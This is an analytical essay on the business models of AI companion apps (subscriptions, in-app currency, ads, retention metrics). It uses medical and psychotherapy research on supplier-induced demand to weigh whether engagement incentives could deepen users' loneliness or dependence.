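# Could companion AI built for engagement create the dependence it claims to relieve?

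## What are AI companions, and what do their makers earn from?

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, a partner or a confidant. Several companies sell them as a remedy for loneliness. A customer who gets lasting relief may have no more use for the chatbot and cancel, so the company can earn more if the relief is temporary. Health economists have studied a similar problem, which they call induced demand, for about fifty years. A doctor who is paid for each service can earn more by recommending services that the patient does not need.

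Earning money from repeat use does not prove that a company makes its customers lonelier. Barbers also depend on repeat visits, but they don't cause hair to grow. The wish for company may likewise return no matter who meets it. To tell whether companion AI meets a recurring need or deepens it, we first need to know what the products are, who uses them and who pays.

### The products and their users

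Companion AI is any chatbot that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing emotional relationship such as friendship, romance or support. The term therefore includes general-purpose chatbots when people use them this way. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 platforms, counted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alongside the dedicated apps because people talk to them about their feelings.

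Among the dedicated products, Replika gives each user a single companion with an animated body and a room. Character.AI offers a very large number of characters that other users have written, and the most popular come from games and anime. Chai works in much the same way. Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is older than the kind of language model that runs the other three. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) report that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025.

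Most people who look to AI for emotional support use a general chatbot, though. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Of those who had done so at all, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used a product designed for companionship.

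American estimates of AI companion use differ, and most of the gap seems to come from the definition. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users" in May 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a survey that February, reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and only 4% for companionship. Elon's figure includes anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven personal purposes. Amusement was by far the most common, at 66% of the group, while only 20% had turned to AI when lonely. That 20% amounts to about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, whatever the purpose, and 8% had used Character.AI.

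Younger people are more likely to turn to chatbots for emotional support. One in five American adults under 30 does so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). For teenagers, the numbers again depend heavily on the question. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported in July that nearly three in four Americans aged 13 to 17 had used companions and half used them regularly. A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teens of the same ages for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). They found that 64% used chatbots at all, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The gap reflects the different questions rather than a drop in use, since trying a companion once, perhaps as a toy, is a much lower bar than seeking comfort from it.

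Figures from more recent surveys fall in between. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, 37% of American children aged 9 to 17 who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion.

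So a theory about Replika's incentives covers only a small part of the emotional support people get from AI. OpenAI sells the same ChatGPT subscription to a programmer and to a lonely person who can't sleep, and the lonely person's evening conversations may have little effect on its finances.

### What the makers promise and what they charge for

Dedicated companion apps explicitly advertise relief. Replika's website promises a companion who is "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." Its app-store text mentions better mental well-being, and Paradot, a smaller rival, offers "support, companionship, solace". Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, spoke on a podcast of "billions of lonely people" and called this a very cool problem. Claypool (2026) quotes the remark in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for Public Citizen, a US advocacy group that considers these products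 unsafe.

Claypool also cites a Harvard case study of Replika that fits poorly with the advertising. The company's own research found that its heavy users tended to be people with serious problems, such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness, divorce or job loss. Executives and investors considered turning Replika into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said, "There are health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge." The decision was defensible, because nobody knew whether such a chatbot was safe as treatment. But it meant the company sold comfort to some very unwell people without taking on a clinic's duty to make them better.

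The best evidence on how companion apps charge comes from Rauh and colleagues, who walked through five widely used apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) in November 2025. They followed a script in each one, first as a new user, then through every free feature, then as a paying customer.

All five sell a subscription. Nomi's lets customers create more than one companion, and Paradot tells prospective subscribers that their companion will become "smarter, more emotionally aware". General chatbots also have companion features for subscribers. xAI released its animated Grok companions for paying subscribers. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested. OpenAI brought it back for those who paid, so for a while attachment to that model was a reason to subscribe to ChatGPT.

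All five apps also sell their own currency, which people can spend on items for the character or on more and better generated content. Leftover coins give people a reason to come back. Linky lets people spend coins on random draws of cards, a form of gambling. Replika, Linky and Paradot also give users some free currency for their first visit each day.

Qian and colleagues found that many platforms, especially sexual ones, reserve explicit content and unlimited interaction for premium subscribers. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, users can also unlock features such as more intimacy by taking certain actions that raise their "relationship" level with a character.

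Advertising is a cruder source of income. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a user opens a chat. Of all these arrangements, this is the closest to what economists call fee-for-service, a payment for each unit of service delivered, except that an advertiser pays instead of the user. Some platforms also pay people who design popular characters, based on measures such as message count.

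Free use earns companies nothing directly. Meta, Google, Snapchat and X all offer companions or companion-like chatbots at no cost, and Character.AI and OpenAI have free versions. A company can accept the expense for market share, hoping that free users will later subscribe, watch ads or at least not become regular users of a competitor's product.

It is hard to establish from outside how much a typical customer pays. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps delayed or obscured the information that a feature cost money, and a reviewer of Linky complained that it had no advertised pricing policy. In-app currency makes spending even harder to work out. Claypool cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures of 118 million companion app downloads in 2024 and revenue on course for a little over $120 million in 2025, which is about one dollar for each 2024 download. Unless subscriptions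 are extremely cheap, most people who install a companion never pay, and the business depends on the minority who keep using the app and pay for it.

The uncertainty is much greater for general chatbots. Qian and colleagues estimate that companion-like use of them brings in between $164 million and $1.8 billion a year. The range is wide mainly because their estimates of the share of use that is companion-like run from 3.4% to 39.8%.

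### What the companies count

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, counted in messages, minutes, sessions or return visits. Retention is the share of users who are still active a set time after they started. Companies track both with a few standard measures.

| Measure | What it counts | How it bears on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | People who use the product on a given day | More people who can see an ad or buy credits |
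| Session length | Minutes from opening the product to leaving it | More paid messages and ad views; under a flat subscription, mostly more computing cost |
| Day-30 retention | Share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after starting | Size of the group that may subscribe or renew |
| Churn | Share of paying customers who cancel in a period, usually a month | Number of months that a subscriber pays |

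The lonely customer in the opening example affects revenue through churn, the share of subscribers who cancel each month. If churn is a constant *c*, the average subscriber pays for 1/*c* months. At $10 a month and 20% churn, the average customer stays five months and brings in $50. Cutting churn to 10% doubles that to $100, with no new marketing or price increase. A seller of subscriptions therefore has a strong reason to keep people from leaving, but much less reason to keep them talking for hours, because every reply costs money to generate. Companies that earn from ads or credits also bring in more when customers talk for longer.

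Churn doesn't distinguish people who cancelled because their lives got better from people who cancelled because the chatbot was dull. Return visits are similarly ambiguous. Qian and colleagues found that people came back to companions meant for care, such as emotional support, only two or three times a month, for about three and a half minutes at a time. Products that mix friendship, romance and practical help drew an average of 16 visits a month, at six minutes each. The care products may do their job quickly, or they may be no good. Qian and colleagues lean towards poor quality as the explanation for similarly low return rates on romantic and sexual sites, and expect use to rise as the products improve.

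Average engagement figures also depend on which users are counted. Qian and colleagues' figure of sixteen six-minute visits a month comes to roughly an hour and a half, while Claypool gives Character.AI an average of up to 93 minutes *a day*. Both can be right, because Qian and colleagues worked mainly from website traffic in early 2025, which includes people who glance at a page and leave. They had much less data on phone apps, where the devoted users of a single popular product may well spend their time.

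### Dependence, and the argument that needs testing

Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce and that, at the same time, no longer brings them a matching benefit.

Dependence differs from ordinary reliance, which is counting on something because it works. One respondent in Elon University's survey lived a very isolated life because of poor health and relied on AI for social needs. That may be sad, but if the conversations still help, it is reliance. Attachment is an emotional bond that shows in sadness at parting. People are attached to their friends and dogs, and this isn't considered a disorder. Kirk and colleagues asked about attachment and reliance separately in their trials. They measured separation distress by asking how sad people felt when the conversations ended, and reliance by asking, among other things, whether people wanted to take problems to the AI between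 sessions and acted on its advice. They also distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Dependence becomes a worry when wanting persists while liking falls.

Surveys so far have measured only parts of this. In Elon University's group, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all, which is a measure of attachment. Common Sense Media found that 20% of the children who used AI, and 42% of those who used it daily, would find a month without it hard. This is closer to the first half of the definition, but it covers all uses of AI, including homework help. On benefit, 77% of Elon University's respondents said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% said they felt worse. These percentages don't show whether the people who would miss AI most are also the people it helps.

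To get from revenue to the charge that companions create the dependence they claim to relieve, three links have to hold:

1. The maker gains from continued use.
2. The product learns to prolong use.
3. Prolonged use leaves people more dependent without helping them.

The maker's gain from extra use is clear enough when its income comes from ads, credits or monthly renewals. The gain is doubtful for a free chatbot with no ads, because each extra message costs the company money that it hopes to recover some other way.

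Even if no one intends harm, a company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the best day-30 retention will tend to select whatever keeps people coming back, including things no designer thought of. Twenty-seven percent of Elon's respondents said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, but a chatbot could give that impression just by ending its replies with a polite question.

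The charge against companion AI depends most on its effect on people, which is also the hardest part to establish. A company can profit from long use and train its product to encourage it, yet still sell something that lonely people would choose even if they fully understood its effects on them.

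## How can a provider create demand for its own service?

A doctor who tells a patient to come back in two weeks usually earns the fee for that visit. Most patients go, because they can't judge whether they need to. Economists who study supplier-induced demand ask when a seller in this position can increase demand for its own service, and how an outsider could tell that it had.

### What the patient cannot judge

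Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, argued that doctors know far more than patients about what medical care will do. Someone buying a sofa, by contrast, can judge its comfort about as well as the seller can, even without knowing how it was made. Patients can't learn enough from experience to catch up with doctors, because few people have the same severe illness often enough to find out which treatment works. They also can't judge what a doctor's knowledge is worth before paying for it, because they would already need to know most of what the doctor knows.

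In Arrow's account, patients respond by handing much of the decision to the doctor. They expect the doctor's advice to ignore the doctor's own interest, a stricter standard than they apply to a barber. Arrow did not accuse doctors of abusing this trust. He thought that medical ethics, licensing and non-profit hospitals existed largely because patients can't check the quality of care themselves and need some other assurance. Patients wouldn't need that assurance, he wrote, if the doctor's pay depended on how much they benefited. But the doctor would then bear the risk that good treatment fails, and many doctors would not want to.

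Economists call goods of this kind credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A diner can judge a meal after eating it, but a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new engine or only an adjustment, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). The mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment) or bill for work that never happened (overcharging). Which of these is a risk depends on what the driver can check. Asking to see the old parts stops a mechanic from billing for a replacement that never happened, but not from replacing a working part. Taxi passengers in an unfamiliar city face the same problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) extends the analysis to language models that act as the expert.

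### From hospital beds to a definition

In 1959 the American health services researcher Milton Roemer and a co-author reported that places with more hospital beds per 1,000 people also had more days of hospital care per 1,000 people. Others turned the finding into Roemer's law, which states that in an insured population "a hospital bed built is a bed filled." Supply may create demand, but the correlation could also have other causes. Hospitals may add beds where people are sicker or prefer inpatient care. Where beds are scarce, doctors may send patients home too early, so new beds fill with people who already needed them.

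Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*, proposed that doctors can exert "direct, non-price influence" on the demand for their own services because they know more than patients. In an ordinary market, extra sellers push the price down, so people buy more. But if doctors with fewer patients recommend more care, use can rise without any fall in price, and the price may even go up. From Canadian and American evidence, Evans estimated that 10% more doctors would lead to about 8% more services. Later studies mostly found smaller responses.

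Most economists now define physician-induced demand as a doctor influencing what a patient wants "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". This definition, which *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) takes from *Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000), is narrower than the idea that more doctors lead to more care.

Whether a doctor has induced demand depends on what the doctor believes. A surgeon who recommends an operation for the fee, while thinking physiotherapy would work just as well, has induced demand, but one who sincerely recommends a useless operation has not. Persuasion alone does not count as inducing demand. Johnson points out that moving patients towards the care that is best for them is part of a doctor's job, as when a doctor talks a reluctant patient into taking blood-pressure tablets. Honest doctors can also recommend different amounts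 of care because their patients and skills differ.

Inducement is therefore a serious charge and hard to prove, because a bill doesn't show what the doctor believed. Informed demand is an easier standard to apply. It is the amount of a service that a person would choose if they knew its effects on them as well as the provider could. Use above that amount is a problem for the patient whether the doctor was greedy or mistaken.

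### A worked example

A small model shows how payment and conscience together affect a provider's choices. It simplifies the hospital care model in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986).

Suppose that a patient's insurance pays for every visit to the doctor. The patient's net benefit from *q* visits, in dollars and after subtracting time, discomfort and risk, is

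*B*(*q*) = 120*q* − 10*q*²

The first visit is worth $110 to the patient, and each later visit is worth $20 less than the one before. The sixth is worth $10 and a seventh would leave the patient $10 worse off, so six visits are best for the patient, with a total benefit of $360.

The doctor knows all this and the patient doesn't, so the patient accepts whatever number the doctor recommends. The doctor cares about money and about the patient, and chooses *q* to make the following sum as large as possible:

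*mq* + *aB*(*q*)

Here *m* is the margin, the doctor's revenue from one more visit minus its cost. The weight *a* measures how much the doctor cares about the patient. At *a* = 1, a dollar of benefit to the patient counts as much as a dollar of income, and at *a* = 0.5 it counts half as much. The sum is greatest where a slight increase in *q* no longer changes it:

*m* + *a*(120 − 20*q*) = 0, which gives *q* = 6 + *m*/(20*a*)

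Under fee-for-service, if each visit costs the doctor $40 to provide and the insurer pays $80, the margin is $40. A doctor with *a* = 1 recommends 6 + 40/20 = 8 visits. The eighth visit earns the doctor $40 and costs the patient $30, so the doctor recommends it, but a ninth would cost the patient $50, more than the doctor would earn. A doctor with *a* = 0.5 recommends 10.

Under capitation, the doctor receives a fixed payment per person per period, so another visit brings in nothing and still costs $40. That makes *m* −40, and the formula gives 4 visits at *a* = 1.

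| Payment | Margin per visit | Weight on patient (*a*) | Visits | Patient's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that just covers cost | $0 | Any above zero | 6 | $360 |
| Fee-for-service | $40 | 1 | 8 | $320 |
| Fee-for-service | $40 | 0.5 | 10 | $200 |
| Capitation | −$40 | 1 | 4 | $320 |
| Capitation | −$40 | 0.5 | 2 | $200 |

The two extra visits in the second row are induced demand in McGuire's sense, because the doctor knows that six is best and recommends eight. Yet this doctor, with *a* = 1, is what Ellis and McGuire call a "perfect agent", one who values a dollar to the patient as much as a dollar to the provider. The doctor gives no weight to the cost to the insurer, which pays for the extra visits.

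The patient may also be quite happy. Eight visits leave the patient $320 better off than no treatment, so a satisfaction survey would probably come back positive. Six visits would have left the patient another $40 better off, but the patient lacks the knowledge needed to notice the loss.

Whether capitation provides too little care depends on whether the cost of providing it counts. If only the patient's benefit counts, six visits are best and four are too few. But the fifth visit is worth only $30 to the patient and the sixth $10, while each costs $40 to provide. If both benefit and cost count, four visits are best, and a perfect agent on a fixed payment provides four. At *a* = 0.5 the doctor stops at two, which is too few by either standard.

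Ellis and McGuire thought the weight was most likely between zero and one. They studied a fixed payment per hospital stay, which creates the same incentive to cut back on care once a patient is in the hospital. They proposed combining a smaller fixed payment with reimbursement of part of the costs. In the example, refunding half the $40 cost of each visit brings the doctor with *a* = 0.5 back to four visits.

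### What happens when the fee changes

If insurers cut the fee from $80 to $60, the margin falls to $20 and the doctor with *a* = 1 recommends seven visits instead of eight. An extra visit now pays less, so the doctor puts less effort into selling it. Economists call this the substitution effect. A doctor who treats several kinds of patient, or offers several kinds of treatment, will also shift towards those whose fees have not fallen.

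The income effect works in the opposite direction. The fee cut makes the doctor poorer, and a poorer doctor may value each extra dollar more. The model above leaves this out because it assumes a dollar always has the same value to the doctor. If each dollar now matters twice as much, we halve *a* and get 6 + 20/10 = 8 visits, as many as before the cut. If each dollar matters four times as much, the doctor recommends 10. So a fee cut can increase or reduce care, depending on which effect is stronger.

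The target-income hypothesis is an extreme version of the income effect, in which doctors aim for a set income and induce just enough demand to reach it. In the example, a doctor who was earning $320 from the patient's eight visits would need sixteen to earn the same after the margin halved. Sixteen visits would leave the patient $640 worse off than no treatment, so a doctor with any concern for the patient would presumably stop well before that. McGuire and Pauly (1991) modeled a range of behavior from profit maximization, where there is no income effect, to target incomes, where the effect is very strong. In his later review, McGuire rejected the target-income hypothesis but found support for the view that doctors do not simply maximize profit.

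### Why informed patients should be harder to induce

A doctor can sell a seventh visit only to a patient who doesn't know that six are enough. Persuading a patient who has read about the condition takes more time and risks the doctor's reputation. Suppose persuasion costs the doctor $20 for each visit beyond the sixth. The margin on those visits drops from $40 to $20, and the doctor with *a* = 1 stops at seven. If persuasion costs $40 or more per visit, the doctor stops at six, even though the fee hasn't changed.

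If doctors induce demand, researchers should find that well-informed patients get less of the profitable care than other patients with the same condition and preferences. The main difficulty is comparing patients whose preferences match. Johnson notes that a patient who shows knowledge of a treatment may also be signalling a preference, and an honest doctor would respond to that too. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier evidence on informed patients as mixed.

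### Why heavy use alone never proves inducement

An auditor who finds that a patient made eight visits, and that the doctor earned $40 on each, cannot tell from the bills why there were eight. The doctor may be the self-interested one in the model. Or the patient may be sicker, with a benefit of 160*q* − 10*q*² that peaks at eight visits, and the doctor may be thinking only of the patient. Or the doctor may have misjudged the model's original patient and sincerely believe that eight visits are best.

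Even proof that the patient needed only six visits would not show that the doctor had exploited the patient's ignorance. McGuire describes two other ways doctors can affect how much care people get, and neither requires misleading anyone. One is to set the quantity. A doctor could offer eight visits or nothing, and a fully informed patient with no other doctor nearby would accept, because $320 of benefit is better than none. This works for medical care because patients can't resell the visits they don't want. The other is to change the quality, for instance by spending more time with each patient, so that people want to come more often. The doctor gains from the extra visits in both cases.

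A doctor can also create unnecessary demand among patients who make few visits. A patient who needs one visit and gets three has had two unnecessary visits, the same number as a patient who needs six and gets eight.

Ideally, Johnson writes, a researcher would compare the amount of care a doctor delivers with the amount the doctor considers best for the patient. Since that is rarely possible, economists look at how care changes when doctors' fees or incomes change. A cut in a single fee is a weak test, because even a doctor with fully informed patients would shift towards services that pay better. A fall in the doctor's whole income is a better test, because a doctor who simply maximizes profit and can't mislead patients has no reason to respond by changing the amount of care, while one who can induce demand may provide more.

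But even this tests both whether doctors can induce demand and whether losing income makes them induce more. If care stays the same after incomes fall, the doctors may not induce demand at all, or they may already have been inducing as much as they were willing to.

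## What has payment per service done in medicine and psychotherapy?

To test for induced demand, economists have looked for cases where doctors' incentives differed but patients' needs did not. They have studied places with more surgeons, years with fewer births, changes in fees, and patients who were doctors themselves. Most of these studies find that financial incentives affect care to some degree. Their results differ on how large the effect is, and even on whether doctors provide less or more care when fees fall.

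### More surgeons, more surgery

The early studies tested whether Roemer's law holds for surgeons as well as for hospital beds. *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations* (Fuchs, 1978) compared 22 areas of the United States in 1963 and 1970. Areas with 10% more surgeons per person had about 3% more operations per person. Fees were also higher in areas with more surgeons, although competition should lower them.

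Surgeons may settle where people want operations, so Fuchs predicted how many surgeons each area would have from measures of how pleasant it was to live there, such as how much its hotels earned per resident. He then related operations to the predicted number of surgeons instead of the actual number. If surgeons move to an area because it is pleasant, and its pleasantness doesn't affect how much surgery people need, any extra operations should be the surgeons' doing. Fuchs also had reason to think that the extra surgeons weren't just clearing a backlog, because the average surgeon did 150 to 200 operations a year, when surgeons considered 400 to 500 a full workload.

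In *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, Dranove and Wehner (1994) applied this kind of analysis to births, and it indicated that more obstetricians lead to more births. An obstetrician can talk a woman into a cesarean but has very little say in whether she gets pregnant, so the method can find inducement where there is almost none. Dranove and Wehner suggest this happens because the method doesn't separate supply from demand as it is meant to, and because it doesn't account well for patients who travel to another area for care. Fuchs tried to adjust for this travel, and estimated that Americans living outside metropolitan areas had about 30% of their operations inside one.

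People in areas with many doctors may also get more care because they have better insurance. *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand* (Wilensky and Rossiter, 1983) used a survey of about 14,000 American households that recorded each person's insurance and who had arranged each visit to a doctor. Doctors had arranged 39% of visits outside hospital at an earlier appointment, patients had arranged 52%, and the rest were referrals or unclear. People in areas with more doctors had more doctor-arranged visits but were no more likely to have surgery. The share of the bill that patients paid mattered more consistently than the number of doctors.

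A follow-up appointment is often good care, so Wilensky and Rossiter separate visits that a doctor initiates from visits that a doctor induces. They concluded that some inducement probably exists, mostly where doctors have the most discretion, but that it isn't large. Other estimates from this period were also well below the 8% that Evans had suggested for 10% more doctors. In a 1986 study that Johnson reviews, Cromwell and Mitchell found 1.3% more elective surgery for 10% more surgeons.

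### Obstetricians with fewer births

Gruber and Owings (1996) avoided many of these problems by following American states over time instead of comparing places. Birth rates fell between 1970 and 1982, which reduced obstetricians' income without any clear reason for mothers to need more surgery. A cesarean paid better than a vaginal delivery. For every 10% fall in fertility, cesareans rose by about six per 1,000 births.

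Johnson counts this among the best evidence for induced demand, though the effect is modest. By her account, obstetricians replaced about 10% of their income this way. They may have recovered more through tests or extra appointments, which the study didn't measure. Some mothers also ask for cesareans. If such requests became more common in the states where birth rates fell fastest, the study's estimate would wrongly include them as demand induced by doctors.

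Between 1989 and 1996 American fertility fell again, by about 10%, but this time the cesarean rate also fell, by about 13%. One explanation is that managed care, in which insurers control treatment and payment more tightly, had spread quickly and removed much of the financial reward for choosing a cesarean. If that is right, the effect of losing patients depended on how doctors were paid.

### When insurers change the fee

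Medicare, the US public insurance program for people over 65, cut what it paid for heart bypass surgery in the late 1980s. Winnie Yip (1998) followed 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State through the cuts. On average they made up about 70% of the lost income by operating more, and those who lost the most increased their operations the most. They operated more on both Medicare and privately insured patients, which suggests that they were trying to restore their incomes. If they had only preferred better-paid work, they would have moved from Medicare patients to privately insured ones.

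The increase may partly reflect changes in billing. As Healthcare Economist's *Effect of decreasing Medicare reimbursement rates on CABG surgeries* (2010) points out, the share of operations billed as the more serious kinds of bypass rose after the cut, and surgeons could have caused that by relabeling the same work. Yip also didn't measure what happened to other treatments for the same patients. If some of the extra bypasses replaced those treatments, total care rose by less than the count of bypasses suggests.

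An older Medicare study by Thomas Rice (1983) points the same way. It used a 1976 change in Colorado that lowered fees in Denver and raised them in the surrounding areas. Each 10% cut in fees was associated with 6.1% more medical services and 2.7% more surgery. But patients' own share of the bill may have changed at about the same time, and the study covered too few years to show whether Denver's trend already differed from that of the surrounding areas.

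Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, seems to work in the opposite direction. In *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1998) examined births from 1988 to 1992 and found that doctors performed more cesareans on Medicaid patients where the program made a larger extra payment for the procedure. Johnson puts the effect at 8.4% more cesareans for a 10% higher fee. Medicaid's smaller extra payment could explain between half and three-quarters of the difference in cesarean rates between Medicaid and private insurance.

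*Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*, a summary by NBER, the American research organization that issued the study, attributes the difference between the two results to how much of a doctor's income is affected. Some doctors specialize in Medicare patients, so a fee cut lowers their whole income and they work more to make it up. Medicaid patients are a small part of most practices, so a cut there barely affects a doctor's total income. Its main effect is to make a cesarean on a Medicaid patient less worth doing.

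However, the Medicaid estimate shrank in a replication with the same data, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*. The replication found that fees and cesarean rates had each been following their own trends, which explained much of the apparent link. Gruber and colleagues had also accidentally left out some births. The corrected estimate was an increase of about one percentage point in the cesarean rate for each extra $1,000 in the fee.

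In 1997 Medicare merged many of the regions it uses to set fees, so fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) found that where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care, with the largest response in elective procedures such as cataract surgery. This makes the simple explanation harder to accept, because these were also Medicare fees, yet raising them led to more care. Perhaps changes of a few percent affected doctors' incomes too little to alarm them, whereas the bypass cuts were large and fell on one specialty. The effects on patients' health were small and imprecisely measured, so it's unclear whether the extra care was worth having.

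More care after a fee rise is also weak evidence that doctors misled anyone. Yip's result is harder for a defender of the profession to explain, because the surgeons performed an operation more often just after it became less profitable.

### Patients who know more

In China, where doctors had a financial incentive to prescribe, Janet Currie and colleagues (2010) tested whether patients who know more get less of the profitable care. They sent actors to doctors' offices as patients, and only some of the actors mentioned that they knew when antibiotics were appropriate. Johnson reports that prescription rates were 25% higher for those who showed no knowledge. Since the actors presented the same case, differences in health can't explain the gap, though some doctors may have heard the remark as a polite request not to prescribe.

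*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2015) found that mothers who were doctors were about 10% less likely to have a cesarean than comparable mothers who weren't. About a quarter of the difference arose because mothers who were doctors chose different hospitals and obstetricians. Some of the hospitals belonged to health maintenance organizations, prepaid insurers that don't earn more from an extra operation. The difference in incentives between hospitals affected cesarean rates among mothers who weren't doctors, but had little or no effect among those who were.

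The second comparison is more persuasive. Doctors may differ from other mothers in their health, in their preferences about surgery, or in how carefully a colleague treats them, and any of these could produce a 10% gap. It's harder to see why such differences would also protect them from the influence of a hospital's finances, unless their medical knowledge played some part.

Earlier comparisons of this kind conflicted. A Swiss survey in 1993 found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have had one of seven major operations. But according to Wilensky and Rossiter, Bunker and Brown had reported in 1974 that American doctors and their spouses had 25 to 30% more operations than the general population. Another American study, with better controls, also found that medical families went to the doctor more often. Knowing more about medicine doesn't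 always lead people to use less of it, since doctors also have easier access to care and may think more highly of it.

### Paying doctors at random

In 1987, Gerald Hickson and colleagues randomly assigned pediatricians in training at one clinic to receive either a salary or a fee for each visit, so greedier doctors couldn't choose fee-for-service. The salaried doctors saw their patients less often, and most of the difference was in check-ups for healthy children. Some of the extra check-ups were probably worthwhile, so the trial shows that payment changed the number of visits but not which number was right. The trial was also small, and trainees, who don't have a practice to keep in business, may not behave like established doctors.

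The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a much larger American trial that began in the 1970s, randomly assigned patients instead. In Seattle it placed some people in a prepaid group practice and gave others free care from doctors who charged for each service. Those in the prepaid practice had about 40% fewer hospital admissions and used about a quarter less care overall, although they saw doctors about as often. But the prepaid practice also had its own staff, management and habits, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from the way care was paid for.

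Neither trial shows whether doctors on a salary gave less care because they stopped inducing unnecessary visits or because they skimped on necessary ones. Johnson makes the same point about the many studies that find less treatment under capitation.

### Dutch therapists and the stepped fee

Psychotherapy is a closer parallel to companion AI than surgery is, because it consists largely of conversation and it's often hard for either party to tell when it has achieved its purpose. Some early American evidence suggests that the way therapists are paid strongly affects how much therapy they provide. Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2014), in *Unintended effects of reimbursement schedules in mental health care*, recount a 1987 study of a single practice that moved its therapists from salaries to fee-for-service, after which visits per therapist rose by 18%. In a study from 2000, therapists who no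 longer earned a fee for each visit provided 20 to 25% fewer visits than those who did.

Their own study is far larger. From 2008, the Netherlands paid self-employed therapists, about a tenth of the sector, one fee for a whole course of treatment. The fee rose in steps with the total minutes. For depression, the average fees in 2008 to 2010 were as follows.

| Total treatment time | Fee |
|---|---|
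| 250 to 799 minutes | €1,038 |
| 800 to 1,799 minutes | €2,050 |
| 1,800 to 2,999 minutes | €3,703 |
| 3,000 to 5,999 minutes | €6,374 |

A therapist who stopped at 700 minutes gave up €1,012 that another 100 minutes would have earned, while one who had just passed 800 minutes would earn nothing more for the next 999. The stepped fee therefore works like capitation between thresholds and like very generous fee-for-service just before one.

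In the model from the previous section, each visit cost the doctor $40 to provide. Under a fixed payment, the doctor who valued a dollar to the patient as much as a dollar of income stopped at four visits. Suppose the insurer now adds a bonus for reaching six. The two extra visits cost the doctor $80 and are worth $40 to the patient, so the doctor will continue for any bonus above $40. If the threshold is eight visits, the bonus has to exceed $160, because the four extra visits cost $160 and leave the patient no better off than stopping at four. At ten visits, it has to exceed $360. The bonus will therefore extend treatments that would have ended a little short of the threshold, but not those that would have ended far short of it.

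Stretching a treatment to reach a payment threshold can help the patient. The patient in the model does best with six visits, so a bonus at six corrects a shortage of visits, but a bonus at ten rewards extra visits that harm the patient.

The Dutch records, which cover about 1.4 million treatments from 2008 to 2010, fit this closely. Very few treatments by self-employed therapists ended just before 800 or 1,800 minutes, and a great many ended just after. Treatments in the other 90% of the sector, made up of large institutions with annual budgets and salaried staff, showed no such gaps and spikes. Douven and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the self-employed therapists' treatment times to estimate how they would have looked without thresholds. They concluded that these therapists had stretched 11 to 13% of treatments past the next threshold, by about 200 minutes each. In the full sample,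 7.4% of treatments had moved past 800 minutes and 3.2% past 1,800. The 3,000-minute threshold had no clear effect, perhaps because few treatments came near it.

On the flat steps, the incentive was to shorten treatment, and self-employed therapists kept it shorter than the institutions did. The raw difference was 22%, mostly because the institutions had sicker patients. Among patients with the same diagnosis and similar severity, the difference was mostly between 2 and 6%. (Douven, Remmerswaal and Mosca (2015), the published version, gives 2 to 7%.) This compares two groups of therapists, so it doesn't show that any therapist's treatments became shorter when the stepped fee was introduced. The shorter treatments may have been efficient, or patients may have received too little care.

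The spikes could also come from therapists overstating their minutes. Therapists recorded their own time, and until 2014 insurers could see only which step a treatment had reached. Some therapists who reported 810 minutes may have provided only 760, which would be overcharging rather than overtreatment. The records don't show which happened, but either way the thresholds changed what therapists reported and what insurers paid.

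In *Do extrinsically motivated mental health care providers have better treatment outcomes?*, Douven, Remmerswaal and Zoutenbier (2016) used the spikes to sort therapists by motive. Most therapists timed their treatments to the financial thresholds, but a minority ignored them. This minority treated patients for less time and reported better results, so the scheme paid more to therapists who reported worse results. However, therapists rated their own patients, and those who ignored the thresholds may also have attracted different patients or scored them differently.

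### Losing a fifth of the patients

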